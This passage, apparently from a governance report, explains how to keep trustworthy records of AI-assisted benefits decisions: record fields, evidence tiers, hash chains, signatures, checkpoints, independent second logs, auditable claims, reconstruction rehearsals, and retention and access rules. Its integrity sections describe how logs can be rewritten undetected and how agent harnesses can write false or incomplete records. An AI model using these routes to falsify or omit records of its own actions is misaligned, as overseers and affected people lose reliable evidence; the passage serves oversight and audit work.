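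*Automated Transparency* (2024), an earlier and much larger analysis, found a similar pattern. Google Shopping used one standard text in the required field for the facts in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok used one in 98.5%. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences there. AliExpress was an exception, giving explanations such as a product's resemblance to a particular logo.

Vague records can result from a badly designed form as well as from unwilling staff. One problem is that the categories in a fixed list may overlap. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories for each decision. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that the catch-all category for breaches of a platform's own terms has subcategories, such as nudity and age restrictions, that overlap with more specific categories. Two categories can therefore both be accurate, with no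 rule for choosing between them. When a language model matched the terms of 31 services to the list, it chose the catch-all 21.4% of the time, more than any other category, although it often disagreed with the one person who checked a sample. A list may also lack the option people need. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), the database has no field for whether an action targets an account or a piece of content, so platforms choose "other" and explain in free text.

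Ranucci and colleagues recommend more mandatory fields, including one for the kind of rule enforced. This would help where the present list offers no suitable choice, but making a field mandatory doesn't ensure a useful entry, since one mandatory field was filled in with "VIDE".

The council could use fixed fields for details with a limited set of correct values, such as the model version, rule number and date, and free text for why this claim falls under the rule. A sample record in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) combines the two, giving each step a set action, such as "reject" or "add", and a short reason, for example that replacing a sensor had not fixed the fault.

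Supervisors can also use Brandes's grading rule, which treats a reason as generic if it would be equally true of any decision of the same type. "The evidence does not support entitlement" fits every stopped claim, while "her February payslip shows earnings above the limit" fits very few. Standard text is harmless where the true answer doesn't vary. For example, software can fill in answer 10 because every tenant can write to the same review desk.

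### The Decision Event Schema

Someone has to write much of Brandes's record by hand, which is impractical for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes the Decision Event Schema, a format that software can largely complete. It combines details normally held separately in models, rule engines, monitoring tools and governance documents. Solozobov designed each of its six groups of fields to resist one way that evidence decays.

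| Field group | How the evidence decays | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Context: inputs, with their sources and versions | *Content staleness*: the logged context no longer matches the real inputs | The log names the address record but not its version |
| Logic: rules, model and output | *Schema drift*: the logged rules differ from those in use | The log still shows a threshold of 70 after someone has changed it |
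| Boundary: other systems involved | *Coverage erosion*: the log covers less of the process as connections multiply | The council adds a summary tool but doesn't connect it to the log |
| Quality: confidence, missing data, age of the oldest input | *Metric erosion*: quality measures weaken or disappear under pressure | Staff stop checking whether the scores are still accurate |
| Human override: who, what and why | *Override accumulation*: overrides become so routine that nobody notices them | Caseworkers reject most recommendations and nobody asks why |
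| Time: date, sequence and codes that reveal changes | *Ground truth delay*: the outcome becomes known long after the decision | The complaint arrives seven months later |

Solozobov took these forms of decay from research on safety and past failures. He has not measured how well his fields resist them, and he concedes that his schema could also decay into box-ticking.

Every entry must state whether a person overrode the system. If so, it must also give the original output, the new one, the time, the person and the reason. An entry for a decision made primarily by a person must always identify that person and give a reason. In the benefits case, if the council classed the stop as the model's decision with no override, the schema wouldn't require the caseworker's identity or reason, although a colleague who rejected the same recommendation would have to give both. The council should therefore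 class every review as a human decision. Even then, the schema would not show whether the caseworker had enough time and information to judge, which Solozobov calls an open problem.

The two formats serve different readers. Solozobov's gives an investigator technical detail about many decisions in the same form, but it has no field for what a decision does not establish or how the tenant can challenge it. By default, it stores personal data only as hashes, so a reviewer would have to get the original data elsewhere. Brandes's format is for someone who needs to understand one decision they weren't there for. It requires less information about the model, and its list of evidence types has no entry for a model's output, which Brandes had to record as a "system event".

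A council could use both by creating an entry for each link automatically and keeping one decision record that cites those entries. Solozobov's schema excludes generative AI with open-ended output, so the language model's summary would need separate treatment. The council could still list the summary as an input to the caseworker's decision and keep the full text in the model's log.

### How much to record for each claim

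Solozobov proposes three *evidence tiers*, so that an organisation can keep more evidence about more important decisions. The sizes are his estimates. The last column applies the tiers to the benefits office and adds what staff would write.

| Tier | What the entry holds | Size | Use in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Identifier, time, type of decision, output, whether a person overrode it | 200–500 bytes | Claims that pass the filter without review. Staff write nothing |
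| Sampled | The above, plus the inputs and a shortened account of the logic | 2–5 kilobytes | Reviewed claims that continue. The caseworker writes a three-line journal entry |
| Full | All six groups | 5–20 kilobytes | Stopped payments, and a random sample of all other claims. Staff complete the ten answers |

Each entry states its tier, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from one that has lost something.

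Solozobov designed the tiers for systems so fast that full logging would slow them down. A benefits office doesn't have this problem. A caseworker's fifty full entries a day, at 20 kilobytes each, take up one megabyte. The office could easily store the full automatic entry for every reviewed claim and use the tiers only to decide how much people write.

The council should choose the tier mainly by what the tenant could lose. If it used only the model's score, the claims the model wrongly scored as safe would have the least detailed records, and nobody could study those errors. The council also should not reserve full records for overrides, because the tenant lost her benefit when the caseworker agreed with the system.

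### When a log is enough

Many events need no decision record. Under Brandes's test, which is question 2, an ordinary log entry is enough if nothing was unsettled. There is normally nothing to dispute when a tenant asks the council to end her claim because she has moved abroad, when the payment system carries out an approval, or when a model produces a score that nobody acts on. A decision record is worth writing when people who took no part in a decision will rely on it and could read too much into it.

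A claim can be unsettled whether a person or a program made the decision. In Brandes's clinical trial example, a program applies a fixed rule to decide whether a change is important enough to review. He still treats the claim about the change's importance as unsettled, because the trial's sponsor could dispute the choice of rule, and applying the rule's exception for administrative changes takes judgment.

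The council's threshold is a similar case. Sending a claim that scores 83 to review needs only a log entry, because checking that 83 is above 70 is arithmetic. But someone had to choose 70, and another number could have been defensible, so the council should write a decision record for that choice, much as a software team would write an architecture decision record. In it, the council would name the person who chose the threshold, give the evidence for it, and state that a score above 70 does not establish that a tenant isn't entitled. Every later log entry could then cite this record.

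## Checking that the record is true and complete

Once the tenant complains, some people at the council have a reason to want the record changed. Someone could change the caseworker's recorded time from 40 seconds to 14 minutes. The software may also have failed to log something he saw on the day. A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since it was written, and *completeness* if it contains everything it should. Neither guarantees that an entry was true when someone wrote it, so nobody can establish the fidelity of a decision record from the record alone.

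### A hash chain with three entries

A hash is a short code computed from a text. If one character of the text changes, the code changes completely, and there is no practical way to find a second text with the same code. In a *hash chain*, each log entry also contains the code of the entry before it. The codes in this example are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Code of previous entry | Own code |
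|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim scored 83 and went to review | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | Caseworker accepted after 40 seconds | 4f1a | 7c0e |
| 3 | Supervisor approved batch of 25 | 7c0e | d258 |

The software computes each entry's code from its text and the previous entry's code. To check the chain, an auditor repeats the calculation for entry 1 and compares the result with the code stored in entry 2, then does the same for entries 2 and 3.

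If someone changes entry 2 in October to read "after 14 minutes", its code becomes 91b3. Entry 3 still contains 7c0e, so the check fails. The auditor learns that the two entries are inconsistent, but not who changed the text or what it said before. Deleting entry 2 would break the chain in the same way.

Suppose instead that on 2 March the screen warned the caseworker about the old address, he dismissed the warning, and the software logged neither event. The log still has the same three entries with the same codes, and the chain is still valid.

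The log is identical whether or not the warning appeared, so any check that uses only the log must give the same answer in both cases. Zhao (2026) uses this argument in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* to prove that no amount of signing or chaining can show that a party's own log is complete. Financial auditors already check separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded.

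A chain alone cannot reveal two kinds of tampering. The first is a change to the last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's code. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the chain revealed the change at every position except the final entry in the log. The second is a change by someone who controls the whole log. That person can change entry 2, for example, and then recompute every code after it. The new chain is valid, so only someone who kept one of the old codes can tell that it is not the original.

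### Signatures, timestamps and checkpoints

A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. It shows whose key signed an entry, so an employee without the key can't replace the chain unnoticed. Someone with the key can still rewrite the log and sign it again. *Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed made tampering detectable.

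An *outside timestamp* shows that a record existed by a certain time. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to prove a document existed before a given moment, someone has to cause an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe. Publishing the document's hash works because nobody could have computed the hash before the document existed, and it doesn't reveal the contents. The paper suggests newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety has used this method since 1995, and *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) shows one of its hashes printed in the New York Times.

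An organisation doesn't need to publish a hash for every record. Bayer and colleagues describe a company that chains its own accounting records and sends only the final hash for each period to an outside service. The council could do this every evening with its logs and decision journals. If the caseworker's journal entry was in the chain on 2 March, nobody could plausibly accuse him of writing it after the complaint. The method behind a timestamp may weaken over the years, but the council can renew the timestamp by timestamping the document and its old certificate together, as long as it does so before anyone breaks the old method.

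A *checkpoint* is a copy of the chain's latest code kept by another party, such as the council's external auditor. The auditor can later recompute the chain from the council's log and compare the result with the checkpoint. This protects every entry up to the checkpoint, including the last one, against anyone at the council, even the holder of the signing key. Entries made since the latest checkpoint remain exposed, so a nightly checkpoint leaves up to a day's entries open to change.

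Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that an organisation can tamper with its log undetected if it knows nobody will audit a checkpoint. Auditors also have to compare their checkpoints with each other, because a dishonest organisation could show each of them a different log. Crosby and Wallach reduce the data needed for checking by arranging the codes in a tree, where each code covers the two below it. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one event is present can take 800 megabytes with an ordinary chain and 3 kilobytes with their tree.

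The choice of outside party depends on who might end up in dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that prevents rewriting enough for internal audits. Two organisations can use an auditor or timestamping service they both trust. If they can't agree on one, they can put the codes on a public blockchain, which Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. The council and its vendor could name an auditor in their contract.

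None of this reveals an event that never reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because their recorder can't detect an action that bypasses it. Numbering the entries helps a little. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing separate recorders at the points an AI agent has to pass through in order to act, such as calls to the model or to other software. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a log that runs 41, 42, 44 is missing entry 43. But an action that takes an unmonitored route gets no number and leaves no gap. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its evidence as "complete by construction", but for the same reason, that can be true only of decisions that pass through the architecture.

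### Checking a log against a second one

A *harness*, the software that runs an AI agent, uses tools on the model's behalf and also writes the log of what happened. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *HEARSAY* whether someone who was not present can check such a log.

A language model first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and quoted the file and line behind each finding. It found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep an append-only log that only the framework writes, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A model from another company also found no record that an outsider could check, and it agreed with the first on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

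Next, they made a harness write 28 false records, each protected by the harness's own hash chain. The chain was valid on all 28, as designed, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Records can also be incomplete when no one has altered them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked calls the model had made, for this or a similar reason. Such gaps were much rarer overall. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

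Careful reading doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues had five harnesses carry out fourteen programming tasks in 140 runs, then asked three AI models to say from the records what fault the agent had worked on. The models also read 115 pairs of records, each an original and a copy with one alteration, without seeing the two side by side. Groups of volunteers did similar tasks on smaller samples or in teams.

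| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered records altered | Called originals altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive because it also flagged two in five originals. The models also overstated the share of their quotations that were based on anything beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. So a reviewer who correctly traces the stopped benefit to an old address could easily overlook a missing or false entry.

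An *independent record* did work. This is a record of the same events kept by a party or system that the recorded party doesn't control. Dai and colleagues' test environment kept its own log of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of the programs started and files changed. Software then compared the two logs to find events missing from the harness's record, and entries in that record with no match in the independent log, which had been added or altered.

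In the strictest test, they fixed the comparison rules before producing 84 new runs with another company's model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing calls in 15 of those records, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent. In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules set in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 originals, mostly because of one harmless feature of the logs. An organisation should therefore expect to adjust the rules to each log format before relying on them.

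The experiments covered only programming tasks of up to seven minutes, so the percentages may not carry over to casework. The reason for the result, that a second log contains information the first one lacks, does carry over. It also matters who keeps the second log. Dai and colleagues ran the test environment and could have rewritten its log, so they checked it against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched.

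The council could get similar evidence from its suppliers. The company that provides the language model may have a copy of the request for the tenant's summary, and the vendor should have its own log of the score. A contract can require both to keep these records and hand them over. But matching records would prove only that the vendor's model used the old address, not that the address was right.

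### Claims that records can settle

Which independent records an organisation needs depends on what it wants to be able to prove. Zhao's example is a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. Nobody can check this as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which emails it covers or where the evidence is. Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when four things are fixed in advance:

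- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for deciding

The auditable version of the claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, each email must match a *grant*, a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

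Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an *authorisation server* logs the grants, and the *mail gateway*, which every external email must pass through, logs the deliveries.

The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is *supported* only if evidence shows that the records cover every email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Zhao works through five situations.

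| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable: settings don't show which emails the agent sent |
| The server logged a grant at 10:02:11 and the gateway a delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment as in the agent's log | This email complied |
| The agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window. The gateway delivered it, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | Claim contradicted |
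| The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email: a grant may have existed |
| The agent's signed log is valid and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth: a person may have used the account |

In the third row, the log entry saying that the user clicked to confirm is not enough to show approval, because it was written by the interface of the agent under examination. The entry also shows only that someone using that account clicked a button. The policy requires an approval, recorded by the authorisation server, for that recipient and that attachment.

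IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the body that develops many internet standards, makes the same distinction. It says an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorisation. The agent should instead have the authorisation server ask the person, for example through an app on their phone, so that the agent never handles their login details. The server then has its own record of the answer, though this record still doesn't show what the person understood or intended.

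A grant can cover several documents for one recipient. Zhao defends this because asking people to approve every action separately may lead them to click without thinking. A batch can still be checked as long as the approval lists what is in it.

Zhao invented the email case to teach the method and has not tested it on real audits. The proofs also assume that independent systems record accurately and that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. That last assumption is optimistic, so an auditor should compare the logs in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did. Still, stating the claim first takes little effort and prevents an organisation from choosing the evidence after seeing it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically, but leaves organisations to work out which records would settle a particular claim.

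### Second records of a supervisor's approval

The council might say that a supervisor approves every stopped payment. An auditable version would be: "For every housing benefit payment stopped from 1 to 31 March, a supervisor recorded approval under that claim's number before the payment was stopped, as version 4 of the procedure requires." The casework system's log supports this, but a reviewer also needs a second record from outside that system, and several may already exist.

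| Second record | Who or what writes it | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in log | The council's login system | When her account was in use, and on which device | Whether she was the person using it |
| Approval by phone | An authorisation server | Which claim numbers she approved, and when | Whether she looked at the claims |
| File access log | The document store | Which files her account opened | Whether she read them |
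| Payment log | The payment system | When each payment stopped, and on which approval | Whether the approval was justified |
| Decision letter | An outside mailing company | What the council told the tenant, and when | What happened inside the council |

These records are independent only if the supervisor, her team and the supplier of the casework system can't change them. If the same administrator can edit all five, they do little to detect deliberate tampering, though they may still help reveal an accidental gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend recording the approver's identity, the time of the approval and the exact prompt she saw, with a signature that ties her to that specific action.

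Suppose the payment log lists 212 stops in March and the authorisation server lists approvals for only 209 of them. Three payments stopped without a recorded approval. If the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved those stops, the three cases contradict the council's claim. If the server was down for a day, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether anyone approved them. The reviewer should also look for approvals without a matching stop, which could mean that a stop failed or that someone entered a false approval.

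It is harder to show that the supervisor *checked* each claim. A complete file access log can show that her account opened none of the 25 files but, like the caseworker's interface data, it can't show how carefully she read any that it did open. A timestamp can prove when the caseworker wrote down his reason, but there is no independent record of his reasoning or anyone else's.

A small council should probably start by comparing its casework log with its payment log every month. Both logs already exist, and comparing them can reveal missing approvals, which a hash chain can't. Sending a nightly code to the auditor is a cheap second step. It is most useful when people inside the council could gain from changing the log, as they may after a complaint.

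### Rehearsing the reconstruction

The council can test whether its records are good enough by having an outsider use them to reconstruct past decisions before anyone complains. This is harder than tracing one payment through the logs, because the outsider has to recover the grounds and authority for each decision as well as the steps it went through.

1. Draw a random sample of, say, 60 stopped payments from the payment log. Don't draw it from the decision records, because a decision that nobody recorded could never be chosen. *RSI-Prime* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own audit. Its reviewers checked 400 decision records and accepted nearly all of them, but the audit can't show how many decisions had no record.
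2. Choose someone who had no part in the decisions, such as an auditor from another council. Give them the records a real reviewer would receive, and don't let staff fill in the gaps from memory.
3. Decide beforehand what counts as success. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) counts a decision as reconstructable only if an independent engineer can find the action, the alternatives considered and the reason for the choice. The council should add the material used, the rule applied, and who decided with what authority. A case with any of these missing fails.
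4. Have the outsider write a short account of each decision and cite a record for every statement. Then compare the accounts with independent records, such as the letters sent to tenants.
5. For every failure, write down which record was missing and who could have made it. Fix the cause and repeat the exercise with a new sample.

Solozobov uses grades that could help with the fifth step. He marks each part of a decision as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, absent from the log, or present in the system but closed to inspection. The council has to start recording anything that is absent, but it may need a new contract term to see something that a vendor withholds.

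*Brain API* (2026), which describes software that controls what AI agents may do, reports a test of this kind. The software's decision records answered all six questions an auditor might ask, while an ordinary log answered two. The researchers also worked out the software's choice from the record alone in 10 of 10 cases. The records were therefore sufficient to repeat the choice, but they could still have been false. *EnvOS* (2026) warns of the same problem when two programs reconstruct events from one archive. Agreement between them probably means that neither made a processing error, but the archive itself could still be wrong. The comparison in step 4 is meant to catch errors in the record itself.

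Suppose the outsider successfully rebuilds 54 of the 60 decisions, or 90%. Because this is only a sample, the true rate could be higher or lower. A common way to calculate the range is the *Wilson interval*, where *p* is the share rebuilt, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 60, this becomes (0.932 ± 0.082) ÷ 1.064, or about 80% to 95%. If the council stops 1,000 payments a year, it would probably be unable to reconstruct 50 to 200 of them. By the same formula, the 10 out of 10 in *Brain API* is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

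A larger sample would narrow the range, but slowly. Checking 600 decisions would take ten times the work, and if the outsider rebuilt 540 of them, the interval would be about 87% to 92%. The council would usually learn more by checking 60, fixing what went wrong and checking another 60. The six failures also deserve more attention than the percentage. If five came from batch approvals that didn't list their claims, one change to the software could fix most of the problem.

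Some of the 54 successes may be false. Dai and colleagues' readers gave good accounts of records that had been altered, and a human outsider could also produce a convincing story from incomplete evidence. Zhao proposes testing the auditing method by removing records from cases with known answers. The council could do this with copies of a few cases outside the 60. If the outsider reports that those cases can't be decided and names the missing record, the other results are more credible. If the outsider reconstructs them without noticing the gap, the council should recheck the 54.

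## Deciding how long to keep records and who may read them

In the benefits case, the tenant complains seven months after the council stops her payments. If the council and its vendor delete their scoring logs after six months, nobody can check which address the model used. But the logs also hold details of the tenant's private life and the caseworker's working day, so the council needs a reason to keep them and a rule about who can open them.

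### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its record-keeping duties on *high-risk* systems, including those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. It doesn't apply to a British council, but if the council were in an EU country, the scoring model would probably count as high-risk. The vendor would be the *provider*, which puts the system on the market, and the council would be the *deployer*, which uses it.

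| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person it affects, on request |

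According to the *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a benefits score, so it doesn't name the address or the threshold as required fields.

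According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers must keep automatic logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The rule doesn't cover a caseworker's journal, which isn't an automatic log. It may not cover the language model's summaries either, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. Years later, an authority could therefore find out how the vendor tested the model, but not what the model did with a particular claim.

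These logging duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The dates moved mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Public authorities may have longer. If a benefits system is in use before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the vendor and the council have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

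Articles 73 and 86 kept their original date of 2 August 2026, but this makes little difference. The European Commission explained in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that duties like these have no practical effect until the rules for classifying systems apply, because no system counts as high-risk before then. The Commission was describing its proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same rules.

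The duty to explain a decision can outlast the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but sets no deadline for asking. A tenant who asked after seven months would still be entitled to an explanation, but the council might already have deleted the evidence for it. Six months is therefore arguably not "appropriate" for decisions that people often challenge late, though no court has had a chance to rule on this.

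### Standards and American rules

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets common requirements for logging events in AI systems and is meant to settle more of what a log should contain. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft, the last stage before publication, and *Artificial intelligence*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, already gives it a 2026 edition number. European standards bodies are preparing a separate logging standard for the AI Act. According to iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*, they plan to publish it on 30 May 2027, only six months before the first duties begin. Providers don't have to follow these standards and can comply with the Act in other ways.

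In the United States, how long records must be kept depends on the sector and the state. Under Regulation B, a federal rule on credit, lenders must generally keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Both periods are much longer than the AI Act's minimum. Regulation B also covers information the lender used even if no machine logged it, so the records kept are closer to what someone reviewing a single decision needs.

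### Setting the period from the delay

The vendor's model scored the tenant's claim on 2 March. If the council keeps log entries for six months, it deletes this one on 2 September, before her complaint arrives on about 2 October. The vendor may also delete its copy on 2 September, because the AI Act sets the same minimum retention period for providers and deployers. The council would then lose both its own record and the vendor's independent one.

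The case file would still hold the letter, the caseworker's acceptance and the supervisor's approval. A reviewer could see that the council had the new address and that two people failed to act on it, but could not show that the model had used the old one. If an organisation keeps its case files longer than its machine logs, as many probably do, blame will tend to shift to the people named in the files.

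A better way to decide how long to keep records is to measure how long it takes to discover errors. Suppose the council reviews old cases and finds 200 wrongly stopped payments.

| Time since the decision | Errors discovered by then | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 | 45% |
| 6 months | 136 | 68% |
| 12 months | 176 | 88% |
| 18 months | 190 | 95% |
| 24 months | 196 | 98% |
| 36 months | 200 | 100% |

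With six-month retention, 64 of the 200 errors are discovered after the log has been deleted. Keeping logs for 12 months preserves the evidence in 40 of these cases. Extending the period to 18 months preserves it in another 14, and extending it to 24 months in only six more. The council might reasonably choose 18 months and add one month to give someone time to register a complaint and stop the automatic deletion. If tenants can still appeal or sue after 19 months, the council should consider keeping records of stopped payments for longer.

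The table will probably make the delays look too short. Errors that nobody has discovered aren't in it, and a council that deletes its logs early may have rejected late complaints for lack of evidence. Recent decisions also distort the result, because the errors that take longest to find haven't been found yet, so the council should count only decisions at least three years old. Full checks on a random sample of claims would reveal some errors that no tenant reported.

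How long the council keeps its logs also determines how many other victims it can find. The vendor's address record dates from the previous August. If the vendor's data stopped updating for everyone that month, the fault had been affecting scores for up to 14 months by the time of the complaint. Six months of logs would go back only to April, leaving the council with no list of the tenants whom the model scored using old addresses in the eight months before that. Nineteen months of logs would cover the whole period.

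### Storage and privacy

A benefits office can store its records cheaply. Suppose the council scores 100,000 claims a year and reviews 20,000 of them. At 20 kilobytes for each score and half a megabyte for each review, including an image of the screen, it would collect 12 gigabytes a year. Nineteen months of records would fit on a memory stick. Some systems produce far more, such as the mobile apps Chappidi and colleagues cite, which generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. An organisation with that much data may need Solozobov's evidence tiers.

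Privacy is the more serious constraint. EU data protection law, like similar laws elsewhere, restricts records to specific purposes (*purpose limitation*), allows organisations to collect only the data those purposes require (*data minimisation*), and allows them to keep it only as long as those purposes require (*storage limitation*). Keeping records because they might be useful one day satisfies none of these principles. The measured delay is a much better justification, because the council can show what it would lose by deleting records earlier.

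Chappidi and colleagues warn that organisations tend to collect too much at first and plan to cut back later. Only 18% of the people they surveyed said they were concerned about possible reuse of data. The council's logs could easily be used for purposes other than checking the decision. For example, a fraud team might want to search the 17 documents in the tenant's file.

Deleting too many records can also harm the people the deletion is meant to protect. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force that deleted the face-recognition images of people whom the system had not recognised. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

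One solution is to set a period for each part of the record.

| Record | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score, inputs, model version and threshold | 19 months | Covers 95% of the discovered errors |
| Summary and the request behind it | 19 months | The log can point to the text in the case file, which avoids a second copy of 17 documents |
| Journal entries, screen images and interface data | 19 months | A reviewer has to compare them with the machine entries |
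| Scores that led to no review | Six months, or 19 for a random sample | Few of these people will complain, but the council still needs to study the model's errors |
| Choice of threshold, model instructions and contracts | While in use, plus 19 months | They contain little personal data and explain many decisions |
| Anything connected with an open complaint | Until the dispute ends | Deletion would destroy evidence |

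The log can point to the case file only if the file holds the exact text the language model received, and only while the council keeps the file. When a complaint arrives, the council should also ask the vendor and the language-model provider to stop deleting the records they hold under that identifier.

### Who may read the record

Access to the record should depend on what the reader needs it for. If everyone at the council could open it, the tenant would lose her privacy and the caseworker would write as little as possible, but if only his managers could, nobody else could check their account.

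| Reader | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker and supervisor | Correcting and learning from their own work | Their own entries and the results of later checks |
| Line manager | Running the team | Team totals, without individual journal entries |
| Review team | Finding out what happened | Everything about the cases under review |
| Vendor | Repairing the model | Its model's inputs and outputs, without staff data |
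| Tenant | Understanding and challenging the decision | The decision record, the score and the data about her |
| Court, ombudsman or regulator | Judging or supervising the council | Whatever the law entitles them to |

The software should log each time someone opens a record, and for what purpose. Otherwise the council can't tell whether anyone follows the table.

Under the AI Act as the European Parliament and Council amended it, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination, can obtain documents even if the local council is unwilling to share them. They go through the national regulator for these systems, which can request the documents from the vendor or the local council if necessary. Vendors may object that the records reveal trade secrets, and some respondents to Chappidi and colleagues' survey feared that leaked records would help competitors. This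 is a reason to control who sees a vendor's technical details, but a weak reason to withhold a tenant's own score from her.

### Safety inquiries and the tenant's right to know

Aviation has the best-known rule for separating learning from blame. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN agency ICAO maintains, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. Any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate. Annex 13 also protects witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. An authority may release them for another purpose only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to the current investigation and later ones. Investigators normally publish their final report.

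In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps the analyses that a hospital prepares for a recognised patient safety organisation confidential, and courts generally can't use them as evidence. The Act doesn't protect the patient's original medical record, so a hospital can't hide a chart by attaching it to a safety report.

*Just culture* is a related rule for employers. In EU aviation law, it means that staff aren't punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. If the caseworker spent 40 seconds on the claim because his quota allowed no more, and his colleagues did the same, the council shouldn't punish him. It could discipline him if he had falsely recorded that he read the letter.

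People affected by a decision have a strong claim to see the evidence too. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, argues that consumers can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions unless they can find out how an algorithm contributed to them. It wants explanations under Article 86 to be good enough for consumers to challenge decisions effectively. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, because data protection law already contains a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

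Secrecy is also riskier for a council than for an air accident investigator. Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, and an independent agency usually investigates. A council that wrongly stops a benefit would be investigating itself, and the tenant may be the only outsider who knows about the error. Outsiders found nearly all the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues examined, so a council that kept its logs secret for safety reasons would exclude the people most likely to find its mistakes.

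The health-care rule suggests a reasonable compromise. The tenant, the courts and regulators should be able to read what the council recorded while making the decision, including the score, the summary and the grounds. Statements staff make to a later review should have much stronger protection, since staff may say little without it. The council can promise not to use these statements for discipline, but unless the law allows it, the council can't promise that no court will order their release. It should tell staff this before they speak.

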